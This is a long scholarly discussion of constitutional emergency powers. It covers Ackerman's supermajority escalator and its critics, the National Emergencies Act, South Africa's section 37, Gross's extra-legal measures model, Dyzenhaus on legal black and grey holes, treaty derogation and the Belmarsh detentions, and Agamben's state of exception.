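In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the American constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) doubted that reassurance should be the main goal. They pointed out that the public may be frightened for good reason, and that if the government calms people down, officials lose an incentive to fix what is wrong. Much of the work that prevents attacks, such as translating and collating information, is dull and has to go on all year, so a few months of sweeping power are a poor substitute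 for it.

In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) replied that immediately after a huge attack nobody can tell justified from unjustified fear. He borrowed the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Tribe and Gudridge thought this overstated, because testimony about September 11 showed that officials had been weighing the danger from al-Qaeda well before 2001. Ackerman's reply is convincing for the first week or two but gets weaker after that. By the fourth month the government should have some evidence about the remaining danger, and if it has none, fear is a bad reason to keep people in prison.

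Tribe and Gudridge also expected politicians to overuse the label of emergency. They imagined an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people. Most legislators might privately think this too small to justify emergency powers, but would find it hard to say so to the victims' families. Ackerman had considered a fixed minimum, such as a thousand deaths, but preferred to leave the decision to political judgement. He expected the legislature to rebuke a president who declared an emergency without good cause. That seems optimistic a week after any attack, when a bare majority is enough to extend the emergency. The later votes would probably end such an emergency, but only after it had lasted two months.

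### Detention on suspicion

Detention is the emergency power that Ackerman worked out in detail. After an attack, the security services could hold people on less evidence than an arrest normally requires, for instance because their names were on a watch list. A prosecutor would have to bring each detainee promptly before a judge and state the grounds, but the detainee could not yet dispute them. Lawyers would visit detainees regularly, partly to prevent secret torture.

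After forty-five or sixty days, the government would have to produce hard evidence or release the person, even if the emergency continued. It could not then re-arrest the same person unless it had new evidence that met the ordinary standard. Someone detained on the first day of the example above would have a full hearing by early March.

Innocent detainees would also receive compensation. Ackerman observed that the American government must pay for land it takes for a road, whereas in 2004 thirty-five states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned. In 1988 Congress gave Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War $20,000 each, which he calculated was worth $3.36 for each day of a two-year internment. He wanted the compensation to come from the security services' own budget, to give them a reason to find and release the innocent quickly.

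David Cole, an American law professor, thought it immoral to reassure a panicked public by locking people up on thin evidence. He argued that earlier mass detentions had been futile, including the Palmer Raids on suspected radicals after the First World War and the arrests after September 11.

Ackerman answered the moral objection by comparing detention to quarantine. He imagined a deadly virus escaping from a laboratory in New Mexico, with no test able to detect it for sixty days. Each neighbour would probably be healthy, but one infected person could start an epidemic. He argued that if it is right to quarantine the neighbours, while treating them well and covering their losses, it cannot always be wrong to detain people who are probably harmless.

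That is a good argument against a flat ban on such detention, but a weaker defence of watch lists. Anyone can check who lives near the laboratory, and after sixty days a test shows who is infected. A person may be on a watch list because of a similar name or an informer's grudge, and no test can prove that someone is not a terrorist. Ackerman conceded that detained suspects would attract hatred while quarantined neighbours attract sympathy, and that this would make abuse harder to prevent.

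The detentions also have to prevent further attacks, so the case for them depends on a quick second strike being fairly likely, not just possible. Ackerman reasoned that a group capable of one large attack has probably prepared others, because it is much harder to put people in place once the country is on alert. The security services cannot yet tell which suspects matter, but a wide sweep may catch a few who do. His example was Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and then planned to blow up eleven airliners. But the police uncovered that plot in January 1995, nearly two years after the bombing, and Ackerman's emergency would almost certainly have ended long before then. Tribe and Gudridge noted that since September 11, terrorists outside Israel had mostly struck either several places at once or at long intervals.

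They also complained that Ackerman never fully specified the government's other emergency powers. If Congress lists the powers in advance, the list may not fit the crisis. If it waits, it has to weigh liberty against security in the first panicked days. Ackerman replied that he would allow curfews, and special passes for people who live near reservoirs after an attack on a city's water supply. He would never allow the government to spread false information, because legislators could not then judge whether to renew the emergency. He considered new kinds of surveillance a hard case and left the question open. His examples narrow the problem, but Congress would still have to decide the hard cases before a crisis or in the rush after it begins.

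### Committees and courts

The escalator gives the government a reason to hide its mistakes. After a scandal, party loyalty may preserve a bare majority, but it will not win the opposition votes needed to reach 80 per cent. Ackerman therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The majority would pick the chair from three opposition nominees. In the United States, the opposition would mean whichever party did not hold the presidency, even if it controlled Congress.

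The committees would see every document immediately, decide what to publish, and report to the other legislators before each vote. After the emergency, another inquiry with an opposition majority would have a year to publish its findings.

Even well-informed legislators may follow the crowd. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Tribe and Gudridge warned that people who mostly agree can push one another to extremes, and that repeated votes and supermajority rules might make this worse. Ackerman replied that much of Sunstein's evidence came from juries, whose members are new to making such decisions, while politicians are used to pressure from all sides. He added that the American constitution already requires two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and nobody thinks this makes overrides more likely. The size of the required majority also supports Ackerman's case, because crowd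 pressure could defeat the rule at the last stage only if it left fewer than 88 dissenters in the House and fewer than 21 in the Senate.

Ackerman wanted judges to overrule the initial declaration of emergency only in egregious cases, because he thought a country still reeling from an attack could not wait for a full judicial review. Their main task would be to enforce the end of the emergency. If the Senate voted 75 to 25 for renewal when the rule required 80, a popular president might claim that a small minority was sabotaging the nation and refuse to give up emergency powers. Judges would then have to begin hearing detainees' cases under ordinary law at once. They could tell from the vote alone that the president was in the wrong, without having to assess how dangerous the terrorists were.

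Ackerman banned torture absolutely, but Tribe and Gudridge asked how a judge would decide whether sleep deprivation or very loud music counts. Judges normally draw on a large body of constitutional law for such questions, and Tribe and Gudridge thought his scheme would push that law aside during an emergency. Ackerman agreed that he still depended heavily on judges, but he wanted them to say openly that they were applying lower, temporary standards, so that a decision made in fear would not become a precedent for ordinary times. American law had taken decades to turn against the *Korematsu* decision on Japanese Americans, and he doubted that terrorists would leave the courts that much time again.

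### The National Emergencies Act

Current American law puts the burden on the people who want an emergency to end. By the 1970s Congress had passed at least 470 statutes that gave the president emergency powers, and old emergencies stayed in force for decades. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended those emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president can still declare an emergency alone. It lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice, and presidents have kept dozens of emergencies going this way.

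The Act originally let a majority of both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use such legislative vetoes. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Under Ackerman's rule, 88 representatives or 21 senators could eventually end an emergency by voting against its renewal.

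A president who wants to keep an emergency therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed. Ackerman's rule would not have allowed this emergency, since there had been no attack. Even if it had, the emergency would have failed at the first vote, because 59 of the 100 senators voted to end it.

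Cole used the Act as evidence against Ackerman. It requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but by 2004 neither had ever done so, and Cole saw no reason to expect more of Congress under a new statute. In one of his best replies, Ackerman pointed out that when Congress ignores its duty under the 1976 Act, the emergency continues, which suits the president. Under the escalator, the emergency would lapse without a vote, so the president would have to demand one. Congress could still approve too readily.

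### South Africa's two-step version

South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after long states of emergency under apartheid, has a simpler escalator. Under section 37, an emergency lasts at most twenty-one days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Each extension can last up to three months.

The Assembly has 400 members, so a later extension needs 240 votes and 161 members can block it. In 1999 the African National Congress (ANC) won 266 seats and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. Ackerman pointed to this weakness, though he was delighted that a real country had adopted the principle. With a 70 per cent stage, the ANC would have needed 280 votes, including fourteen from other parties. In 2024 it won only 159 seats, so it would now need 81 votes from other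 parties to reach 60 per cent.

A government can also avoid the rule by using a different law. When COVID-19 arrived, the South African government declared a state of national disaster under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend the state of disaster by a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and it lasted from March 2020 to April 2022.

Cole had raised this problem in 2004, arguing that if other laws give the president similar powers without the escalator, the president will use those laws. Ackerman agreed, and said that his statute would have to repeal or cut back enough of them to make the emergency procedure more attractive. A later critique in The New York Review of Books argued that his plan would free officials to round up thousands of suspects, and would not stop them from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws.

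The case of Jose Padilla, an American citizen, shows why those repeals matter. Agents arrested him in May 2002, and the president then had him held without trial in a military prison as an "enemy combatant". Ackerman argued that under his statute Padilla would have been freed with compensation or charged with a crime long before 2004. Under his timetable, an emergency declared on 11 September 2001 would have needed an 80 per cent vote to still be in force when Padilla was arrested. But the agents first held him under an older law on material witnesses, which the escalator would not have affected unless Congress had also changed that law.

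### Whether Congress would tie its own hands

Ackerman knew that the United States would not amend its constitution to adopt his plan, so he proposed an ordinary statute. But if an extension fails in the Senate by 75 votes to 25, the 75 can try to repeal the statute, which takes only a simple majority. Ackerman thought many legislators who would vote for two more months of emergency would hesitate to destroy the whole system of limits. If they did destroy it, he thought the Supreme Court should take this as a sign of panic and examine the detentions more strictly. Both hopes are reasonable, but the 80 per cent threshold still holds only while a simple majority is unwilling to repeal it.

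Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, responded to *Before the Next Attack*, the book in which Ackerman developed the plan. He made the more basic objection that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. This objection is easy to apply to the escalator. If voters panic and politicians exploit the panic, it is hard to see why those politicians would pass a law to restrain themselves, or keep it once it got in their way.

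Ackerman had partly answered this in 2004. He thought people panic after an attack but not all the time, so Congress should pass the statute in a calm period. That is no more self-defeating than giving a friend the car keys before going out to drink. But he admitted in *This Is Not a War* that Congress might write a bad statute, repeal a good one, or pass another law to get around it.

Politicians also have a reason to resist limits on emergency powers in calm times, because any party may hope to win the presidency. In 1975, Congress rejected a rule that no emergency could last more than thirty days without its approval, even though the Watergate scandal had recently made it unusually suspicious of presidents.

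South Africa looks like the best evidence against Vermeule, though that evidence is limited. The ANC accepted a rule requiring larger majorities for later renewals while it was in power, but it held 252 of the 400 seats when the constitution was written, twelve more than it needed to renew an emergency alone.

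## Breaking the law openly or keeping emergencies within it

Rossiter and Ackerman both wanted the law to provide for most emergency powers in advance. In 2003 Oren Gross proposed that it is sometimes better to leave the law unchanged and let officials break it, provided they admit what they did and accept the public's verdict. Dyzenhaus thinks this gives up on law just when people most need it. Gross and Dyzenhaus both want to protect ordinary law from emergencies, but they disagree about whether it is damaged more when an official breaks a rule or when a court reinterprets the rule to permit what the official did.

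### Locke's warning about good rulers

Gross's idea goes back to Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* describes prerogative as the people's permission for a ruler to act outside the law for their good. The people rarely scrutinize his actions while he plainly does them good. When weak or selfish princes abused this trust, the people passed laws to limit prerogative. Locke argued that such laws took nothing from the prince, who had never had a right to harm the people.

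Locke also thought good rulers could be dangerous, and he quoted a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The English had let their best kings act outside the law without complaint. Later kings with worse intentions cited those acts as proof that the crown had a right to such power, and the people sometimes took it back only after public disorder.

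The good kings had not changed any law, but their successors could still cite what they had done. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that an illegal act will leave the law undamaged.

Like Schmitt's sovereign, Locke's executive decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Feldman, in *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism*, finds an important difference in the role of the people. Schmitt's sovereign claims to embody their will, so nobody is left to judge him. In Locke's account, the people remain separate from the ruler and can conclude that he has become a tyrant. No law can take away their right to judge him, though they have no legal procedure for exercising it.

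### Jefferson and General Wilkinson

The best-known American version of the argument is the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810), written after Jefferson left the presidency. Colvin had asked whether high officials sometimes have a duty to go beyond the law. Jefferson replied that obeying the written law is a high duty but not the highest, because a country that perishes by obeying its laws loses the laws too. His first examples came from the War of Independence, when Washington fired cannon at a citizen's house at Germantown because enemy troops were using it, and the governor of Virginia seized horses, carriages and even men to keep the army together at Yorktown.

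Jefferson's next example is much less persuasive. Suppose the president had learned in 1805 that he could buy the Floridas, but Congress, which could vote the money, was not due to meet for three weeks. Jefferson thought that he should normally wait. But if he could foresee that an opponent such as the congressman John Randolph would drag out the debate until the seller changed his mind, he should buy at once and trust the country to forgive him. The country would have survived without the Floridas, and the president would be breaking the law to get round a legislator who was lawfully delaying the purchase.

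Jefferson asked Colvin to keep his answer private, but he probably expected it to reach print, because Colvin was helping General James Wilkinson with his memoirs. Wilkinson had arrested supposed associates of Aaron Burr, a former vice-president accused of plotting an insurrection or a new republic in the south-west. He sent some of them from New Orleans to Washington, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. He expected Burr's men to come down the river and a British fleet to arrive by sea. There was no fleet, and Burr's force collapsed before it reached the Mississippi.

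Jefferson argued that people must judge an officer who breaks the law in an emergency by what he knew at the time. In return, the officer must act at his own risk. Jefferson excused only those with great responsibilities, and only when much was at stake. When little was at stake and there was time to follow the law, he thought breaking it did more harm than obeying an imperfect rule.

That rule is fair for an honest officer, but a dishonest one can supply much of the evidence about what he believed. Wilkinson was secretly in the pay of Spain and had dealt with Burr before turning against him. The House and the courts were stricter than Jefferson. In January 1807 the Senate voted to suspend habeas corpus, but the House refused by 113 votes to 19. The Supreme Court then freed two of the prisoners for lack of evidence of treason. John Adair, a former senator whom Wilkinson had arrested, later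 won $2,500 in damages from him.

### Dicey on acts of indemnity

The English jurist A. V. Dicey described one legal form the public's verdict could take, an act of indemnity passed by Parliament. Such an act makes illegal conduct lawful after the event, or frees people from liability for it. Dicey denied that the government had any general power to suspend the law in a crisis. Soldiers, like other subjects, could use whatever force was strictly necessary to restore the peace, and a court could decide afterwards whether it had been necessary. If ministers had to do more than this, Dicey thought they should break the law and hope that Parliament would indemnify them.

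Dicey preferred that ministers break the law and seek an act of indemnity afterwards, rather than declare a state of siege, because they could not be sure of getting the act or of how much it would cover. An Irish case shows how much that uncertainty mattered in practice. During the rebellion of 1798, Thomas Judkin Fitzgerald, the sheriff of Tipperary, had a teacher named Wright flogged after finding a harmless note in French on him. Wright sued, and the judges told the jury that the indemnity act did not cover wanton cruelty. The jury awarded him £500, but the government made Fitzgerald a baronet in 1801.

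*Responsible government in the Dominions*, a survey of how Britain's colonies were governed, found that colonial legislatures invariably passed indemnity acts after martial law. Officials had good reason to want these acts, because otherwise a judge might decide calmly, long afterwards and far away, whether each thing they did had been necessary. An officer who knows that an indemnity is coming runs little risk, so the uncertainty that Dicey relied on disappears.

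### Gross's extra-legal measures model

Gross contrasted his model with two more familiar approaches. In the first, which he called business as usual, officials follow the ordinary rules however bad the crisis. In the second, accommodation, legislatures and courts adjust the rules to allow emergency measures. Ackerman's statute is a form of accommodation, as is a court reading an exception into a constitutional right.

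Gross feared that such adjustments would outlast the crisis, as Justice Robert Jackson had in his dissent in *Korematsu*. Jackson wrote that a military order normally lasts no longer than the emergency, but once a court has approved it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use.

Gross's alternative has four steps.

1. An official concludes that only an illegal act will protect the public from a calamity.
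2. The official commits the act, and no one reinterprets the law to make it legal.
3. The official publicly admits what happened and that it was illegal.
4. The public decides what to do about it, either directly or through bodies such as the legislature. It may punish the official and demand compensation for the victims, or it may approve the act, for example by passing an indemnity.

In the dam case, parliament can forgive the official who ordered the evacuation without pretending that the rule about a month's debate always had an exception for emergencies. A later minister who wants to clear the same land for a friend's hotel then has no exception to use.

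Gross considered it an advantage that the official cannot know how the public will react, since that should discourage anyone from breaking the law without a grave reason. But this uncertainty will deter a conscientious official more than a reckless or very popular one.

A German case comes close to the model, though it was a police matter and not a national emergency. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered an officer to threaten a kidnapper with pain unless he revealed where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The kidnapper talked, but the boy was already dead. Daschner recorded the threat in the police file himself. In 2004 a court convicted both policemen but gave them only warnings with suspended fines, which kept Germany's ban on such threats intact while taking the motive into account. But the German court's leniency did not settle Germany's duties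 under the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found the punishment almost token and ruled that Germany had not done enough to remedy the violation.

### Secrecy, cruelty and control of the verdict

The third step fails if the official keeps quiet. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* four years later. Bush then defended the programme as lawful, so he never made the admission that Gross's model requires. In 2008 Congress protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the programme.

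Gross can fairly reply that the model doesn't protect an official who hides the act. But that official may not need protection, since nobody can punish an act they don't know about. Officials can also find a lawyer who will say that the act was legal, which is safer than confessing but still stretches ordinary law.

Disclosure also does little good when the public approves of what is disclosed. In March 1942 an American poll found that 93 per cent of respondents approved of moving Japanese non-citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59 per cent approved of moving American citizens of Japanese descent as well. A public vote would have ratified the policy. Locke's theory has the same difficulty. He allowed even a single wronged person to appeal to heaven, but he reassured readers that such appeals would cause no disorder until a majority felt the harm.

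The legal route did no better in the wartime case, since the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu*. In Gross's favor, a popular vote would at least not have created a judicial precedent, though that would have done little for the people in the camps. A court also has to hear the individual and give reasons for its decision, while voters do not.

The official may also control the people who pass judgement. After the governor of Jamaica, Edward Eyre, put down a rising in 1865, the island's legislature passed an act of indemnity that protected him. The act needed the governor's assent, which Eyre himself gave. When a man named Phillips sued him in England, the courts held that the act barred the claim.

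*Responsible government in the Dominions* explains that Natal's government kept martial law in force until its indemnity act had received royal assent, apparently because it knew the courts would be free to act once the war was over. In a 1907 case from Natal, the Privy Council, the highest court for the colonies, held that the act settled the matter and that judges could not consider whether it was wise.

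In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Congress can still impeach a president and voters can still reject one, but a president who breaks the law in office now risks much less than Gross assumed.

Even when the model works, it only partly limits the precedents that emergency actions set. Politicians are not bound by what their predecessors did, as judges may be by earlier rulings, but they can still cite it, as later presidents have cited Lincoln. Each act the public forgives also makes the next official a little more confident of being forgiven.

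### Dyzenhaus on black holes and grey holes

The opposing view starts from a broader idea of law. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus drew mainly on British, Australian and Canadian cases to argue that law is a moral resource even in an emergency. He thinks law includes principles such as fairness and equality, so officials with wide discretion must still use their power for its proper purpose.

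Dyzenhaus thinks judges need the legislature and the executive to help keep emergencies within the law. These branches can design new institutions when ordinary courts are poorly suited to a crisis. For example, parliament may set up a tribunal that can examine secret evidence. If parliament passes a statute that seems to exclude review, Dyzenhaus wants judges to read it as respecting the rule of law wherever its words allow. If the words don't allow this, he wants judges to say openly that the government has abandoned the rule of law.

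Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal black holes, where the law gives a person no protection against the state, from grey holes, where a prisoner has some legal rights but they are too weak to constrain the government. *Legal Holes* (2009) traces the terms to Dyzenhaus and to the British judge Johan Steyn, who used "legal black hole" for the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay. In a grey hole, for example, a detainee might have a hearing before a tribunal that has to accept whatever the minister says about the danger. Dyzenhaus considered grey holes worse because the procedure makes lawless treatment look lawful.

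He replies to Schmitt that governments create these holes by choice, so their existence does not show that an emergency makes them unavoidable. He contrasts Britain under Tony Blair with Spain, where the government elected just after the Madrid bombings of March 2004 kept its commitment to the rule of law. One comparison cannot show that every government could do the same, but it counts against the claim that a serious attack leaves no choice.

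Dyzenhaus argues against Gross that letting officials step outside the law concedes too much to Schmitt, because it implies that law has nothing useful to offer in the worst cases and so gives officials less reason to look for a lawful response. Where the law has a real gap, as with the evacuation below the dam, he might say that a court could interpret the rule by its purpose. The court could hold that the rule requiring a month's debate was meant to protect residents by stopping governments from taking their land, and that applying it to a few hours' evacuation would defeat that purpose.

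That is a sensible reading of the rule, but Gross would say the judge is creating an exception that a dishonest minister could later exploit. Dyzenhaus can reply that a court can enforce the exception's limits, whereas nobody enforces the limits on public forgiveness. This reply works only if judges are willing to test what the government tells them. The judges in *Korematsu* hardly did so, and a theory that relies on judges needs some evidence that others will do better.

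### Derogation under two treaties

Treaties adopt part of this legalist approach by allowing derogation. A state tells the other parties that it is limiting certain rights because of an emergency, and it remains bound by the rest. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 both provide for this.

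| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Necessity | Only measures that the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Other limits | No breach of other duties under international law; no discrimination based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | No breach of other duties under international law |
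| Notification | Immediate notice to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, with reasons, and again at the end | Full information to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe about the measures, the reasons for them and when they end |
| Rights a state may never suspend | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal punishment; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment |

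A government that proves there is an emergency must still show that each measure it takes is necessary. A flood might justify closing roads, for example, but not banning newspapers.

International bodies have seldom rejected a government's claim that an emergency exists. The European Court held in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961) that an emergency must affect the whole population and threaten the organised life of the community, and accepted Ireland's claim. The main exception is Greece, where army officers seized power in 1967 and said they were preventing a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, found no such emergency. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969, and military rule lasted until 1974.

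Neither treaty limits how long a derogation can last. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2001 that derogations must be temporary and that detainees must always be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful. The European Court has accepted emergencies that last for years. It upheld Britain's derogation over Northern Ireland in 1993, and Britain kept it until 2001.

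A government may also avoid the procedure. Ten members of the Council of Europe derogated from the Convention in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while many others imposed similar restrictions without doing so. Those governments did not necessarily breach the Convention, which permits ordinary limits on some rights, such as freedom of assembly, to protect health. But they never formally declared that their restrictions were exceptional.

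### The Belmarsh detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain wanted to deport certain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not put on trial. Some faced torture in their own countries, and the Convention forbids states to send anyone to face torture. *The Constitution of Law* attributes the government's decision to detain them instead to this rule. Britain could not derogate from the ban on torture, so it derogated from the right to liberty, which normally allows a state to detain a foreigner only during deportation or on a few other grounds. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 then let the home secretary hold such suspects indefinitely without trial. Many of them were held in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London.

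Dyzenhaus noted that the detainees were not altogether in a black hole, because they could challenge the home secretary's assessment before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal with expertise in security. Security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence there, but after reading it they could not normally discuss the case with the detainee, an arrangement that comes close to a grey hole. Still, in March 2004 the tribunal rejected the evidence against one man, a Libyan known as M, and he went free.

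Nine detainees challenged the whole scheme. On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by eight to one. Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to deny that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. The others accepted the government's view, some with doubts, because they thought the question was mainly one of political judgement.

Seven of the judges nevertheless found that the detentions failed the test of necessity. British citizens with links to al-Qaeda could be just as dangerous, and the government had not thought it necessary to lock them up without trial. A foreign suspect could also leave prison at any time by going to a country that would take him. One had gone to France, and Lord Bingham found this hard to reconcile with the claim that the man was a serious danger to Britain. The judges also found that the detentions discriminated unlawfully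 by nationality. Article 4 of the Covenant does not list nationality among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, but Britain had not derogated from the Convention's ban on discrimination, which is broader.

The judges compared how the government treated two groups of suspects and asked it to explain the difference. They did not need to know more about al-Qaeda than the security services to do this. The case is a good example of what Dyzenhaus expects of judges and, like the Leipzig court's ruling on Prussia, is evidence against Schmitt's view that judges always act too late.

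But the ruling did not free the men. The court quashed the derogation order and declared the statute incompatible with the Convention, but under the Human Rights Act 1998 such a declaration leaves a statute in force until Parliament changes it. Most of the nine had been in custody since December 2001, and those still held at the time of the ruling remained there until March 2005. In 2009 the European Court agreed with the House of Lords, and found that four of the men had also been unable to challenge the allegations against them effectively.

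Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which let the home secretary impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet, subject to review by a judge. This was milder than prison, although in 2007 the House of Lords ruled that an eighteen-hour curfew was still a deprivation of liberty. Parliament also removed the discrimination by allowing the orders to be used against British citizens.

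## Agamben: when the exception becomes a normal way of governing

The control orders that replaced the Belmarsh detentions could also bind British citizens. This fits a pattern Giorgio Agamben had described two years earlier, in which governments adopt a measure against a few people in a crisis and then keep it for general use.

In *State of Exception* (2003, English translation 2005), Agamben argued that suspending the law has become an ordinary technique of government, in democracies as well as police states. He thought a government need not declare an emergency in the technical sense. It can legislate by decree and have parliament approve the decrees later, which he considered routine in modern democracies.

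Agamben traced the state of exception to revolutionary France rather than to the absolute monarchy before it. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (Humphreys, 2006) sets out the history. A French decree of 1789 distinguished a state of peace from a state of siege. Governments later invoked similar powers without a siege, in response to strikes, financial crises and, in Italy in 1908, an earthquake. In 1933 Roosevelt asked Congress for as much power to fight the Depression as he would have had in an invasion.

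### The Roman standstill

Most theorists of emergency rule look back to the Roman dictator, but Agamben preferred the *iustitium*. He explained the word by analogy with *solstitium*, the solstice, because the law (*ius*) stands still in a iustitium as the sun seems to at a solstice. In his account, the senate passed its final decree, a declaration of *tumultus* followed, and then a iustitium. Agamben thought the law itself stopped, including the rule that a magistrate could not put a citizen to death without a judgement by the people. He therefore thought translators missed the point when they treated the iustitium as something like a court holiday, as they usually do.

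A consul who kills a citizen during a iustitium is neither applying the law nor breaking it, because no law is in operation. One English version of Agamben's text calls this "un-executing" the law.

Agamben denied that modern emergency rule descends from the Roman dictatorship, because a Roman dictator held a definite office, whereas a modern government can suspend the law without creating such an office. He also thought that calling Hitler a dictator hides how Hitler ruled. The president appointed Hitler chancellor lawfully, and the decree of February 1933 left the constitution in place. Because that decree never lapsed, Agamben described the whole Third Reich as a twelve-year state of exception.

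In this account, all five parts of emergency rule have failed. The government need not declare anything or appoint anyone, its powers extend to killing, nothing ends those powers, and no court can decide afterwards whether the killing was a crime.

The Roman evidence supports less than Agamben claims. He relied heavily on an 1877 study by Adolph Nissen, while historians of Rome tend to read the iustitium more narrowly. Golden, for example, describes a halt to public and commercial business. Livy's story of 458 BC fits that reading well. Cincinnatus, as dictator, declares a iustitium, shuts the shops and forbids private business, then orders every man of military age to report with five days' food and twelve stakes. The Romans stop trading so that they can go to war, and they are under more orders than usual. Livy may be wrong about 458, but he presumably knew what the word meant. His story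 also has a dictator declaring the iustitium, so dictatorship and the iustitium can hardly be rival models.

One of Agamben's main sources is a speech of 43 BC in which Cicero urges the senate to declare a tumultus and a iustitium against Mark Antony. In the same sentence Cicero asks for a levy without exemptions, which suggests that he wanted to suspend the courts to fill the army.

Opimius and Cicero both had to answer for killings under the final decree when they were consuls, though the people acquitted Opimius. Both disputes were about whether the killings had been lawful, which would make little sense if no law had been in operation. Agamben treats the final decree and the iustitium as parts of one procedure, so these cases count against him.

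Agamben could be right about modern governments even if he is wrong about Rome. But his claim that Western law has always needed a lawless space at its centre depends on the Roman case.

### Force of law and bare life

Lawyers have long said that a decree has the "force of law" when it binds people like a statute without being one. Agamben took the phrase from a lecture by the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Agamben argued that in a state of exception, valid rules lose their force and orders that were never law acquire it. In Germany after February 1933, the article on personal liberty was still in the constitution but protected nobody. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, repeatedly said that the Führer's words had the force of law. Agamben called this a force of law without law, and pointed out that a revolutionary organisation can claim it as easily as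 a state.

Agamben used the term "bare life", from his earlier book *Homo Sacer* (1995), for a human being without any legal or political standing. The book's title refers to an outcast in archaic Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. His modern example was the prison camp at Guantánamo Bay. The USA PATRIOT Act let the attorney general detain a foreigner suspected of endangering national security, but required the government to expel or charge him within seven days. President Bush's military order of November 2001 set no such deadline. Agamben concluded that the men at Guantánamo were neither prisoners of war nor accused criminals, only "detainees", and that no law controlled what happened to them.

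An article on Agamben in the London Review of Books (2004) stated the most alarming implication, that only luck, not legal status, separates other people from the inmates. This describes the order poorly, since the order applied only to non-citizens. The government did detain a few Americans as enemy combatants, including Padilla, but for nearly everyone else citizenship made the difference.

### Benjamin's answer to Schmitt

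Agamben built much of his theory on a debate he reconstructed between Schmitt and Walter Benjamin, a left-wing German Jewish critic. In "Critique of Violence" (1921), Benjamin observed that violence usually serves the law. Revolutionaries use it to found a new legal order, and the police use it to preserve the one they have. He asked whether violence could bring down a legal order without founding another, and he called such violence pure or divine.

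Agamben proposed that Schmitt wrote *Political Theology* in reply to Benjamin's "Critique of Violence", to show that no violence can get outside the law. If the sovereign can suspend every norm and still act within the legal order, then even a revolution takes place inside a situation that the law has provided for. Agamben's proposal reverses the usual account, which starts with Benjamin's debt to Schmitt. Benjamin quoted *Political Theology* in his book on German tragic drama (1928) and sent Schmitt a copy with a respectful letter.

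In 1940, as a refugee from the Nazis, Benjamin returned to the subject in the eighth of his theses on the concept of history. He argued that the oppressed know the state of exception is the rule, and that their task is to bring about a real one. Agamben thought this defeated Schmitt's theory, in which the sovereign suspends a norm to restore the conditions in which it can apply again. That theory requires people to be able to tell the exception from normal life. If the suspension never ends, it restores nothing and leaves only violence that is called legal.

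That is a good argument against Schmitt, regardless of who was replying to whom. The claim about influence is more speculative. Schmitt wrote for the journal that published Benjamin's essay, so he may well have read it, but *Political Theology* never mentions it. McCormick's explanation, that Schmitt feared the Bolsheviks, accounts for his interest in revolutionary violence without any influence from Benjamin. It is also unclear what a "real" state of exception would be like for the people living in it.

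### Whether emergencies last and spread

Agamben's book makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The historical claim is that emergencies outlast their causes and spread to new subjects. The conceptual claim is that a state of exception is neither inside the law nor outside it. The political claim is that no legal reform can solve the problem. A reader can accept the historical claim, as Rossiter largely did, and reject the other two.

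Humphreys complained that Agamben offered too little evidence for his claim of a permanent state of exception since the First World War. Humphreys cited estimates that 30 countries were under some form of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986. He thought such figures seemed at first to support Agamben's claim but did little to explain it.

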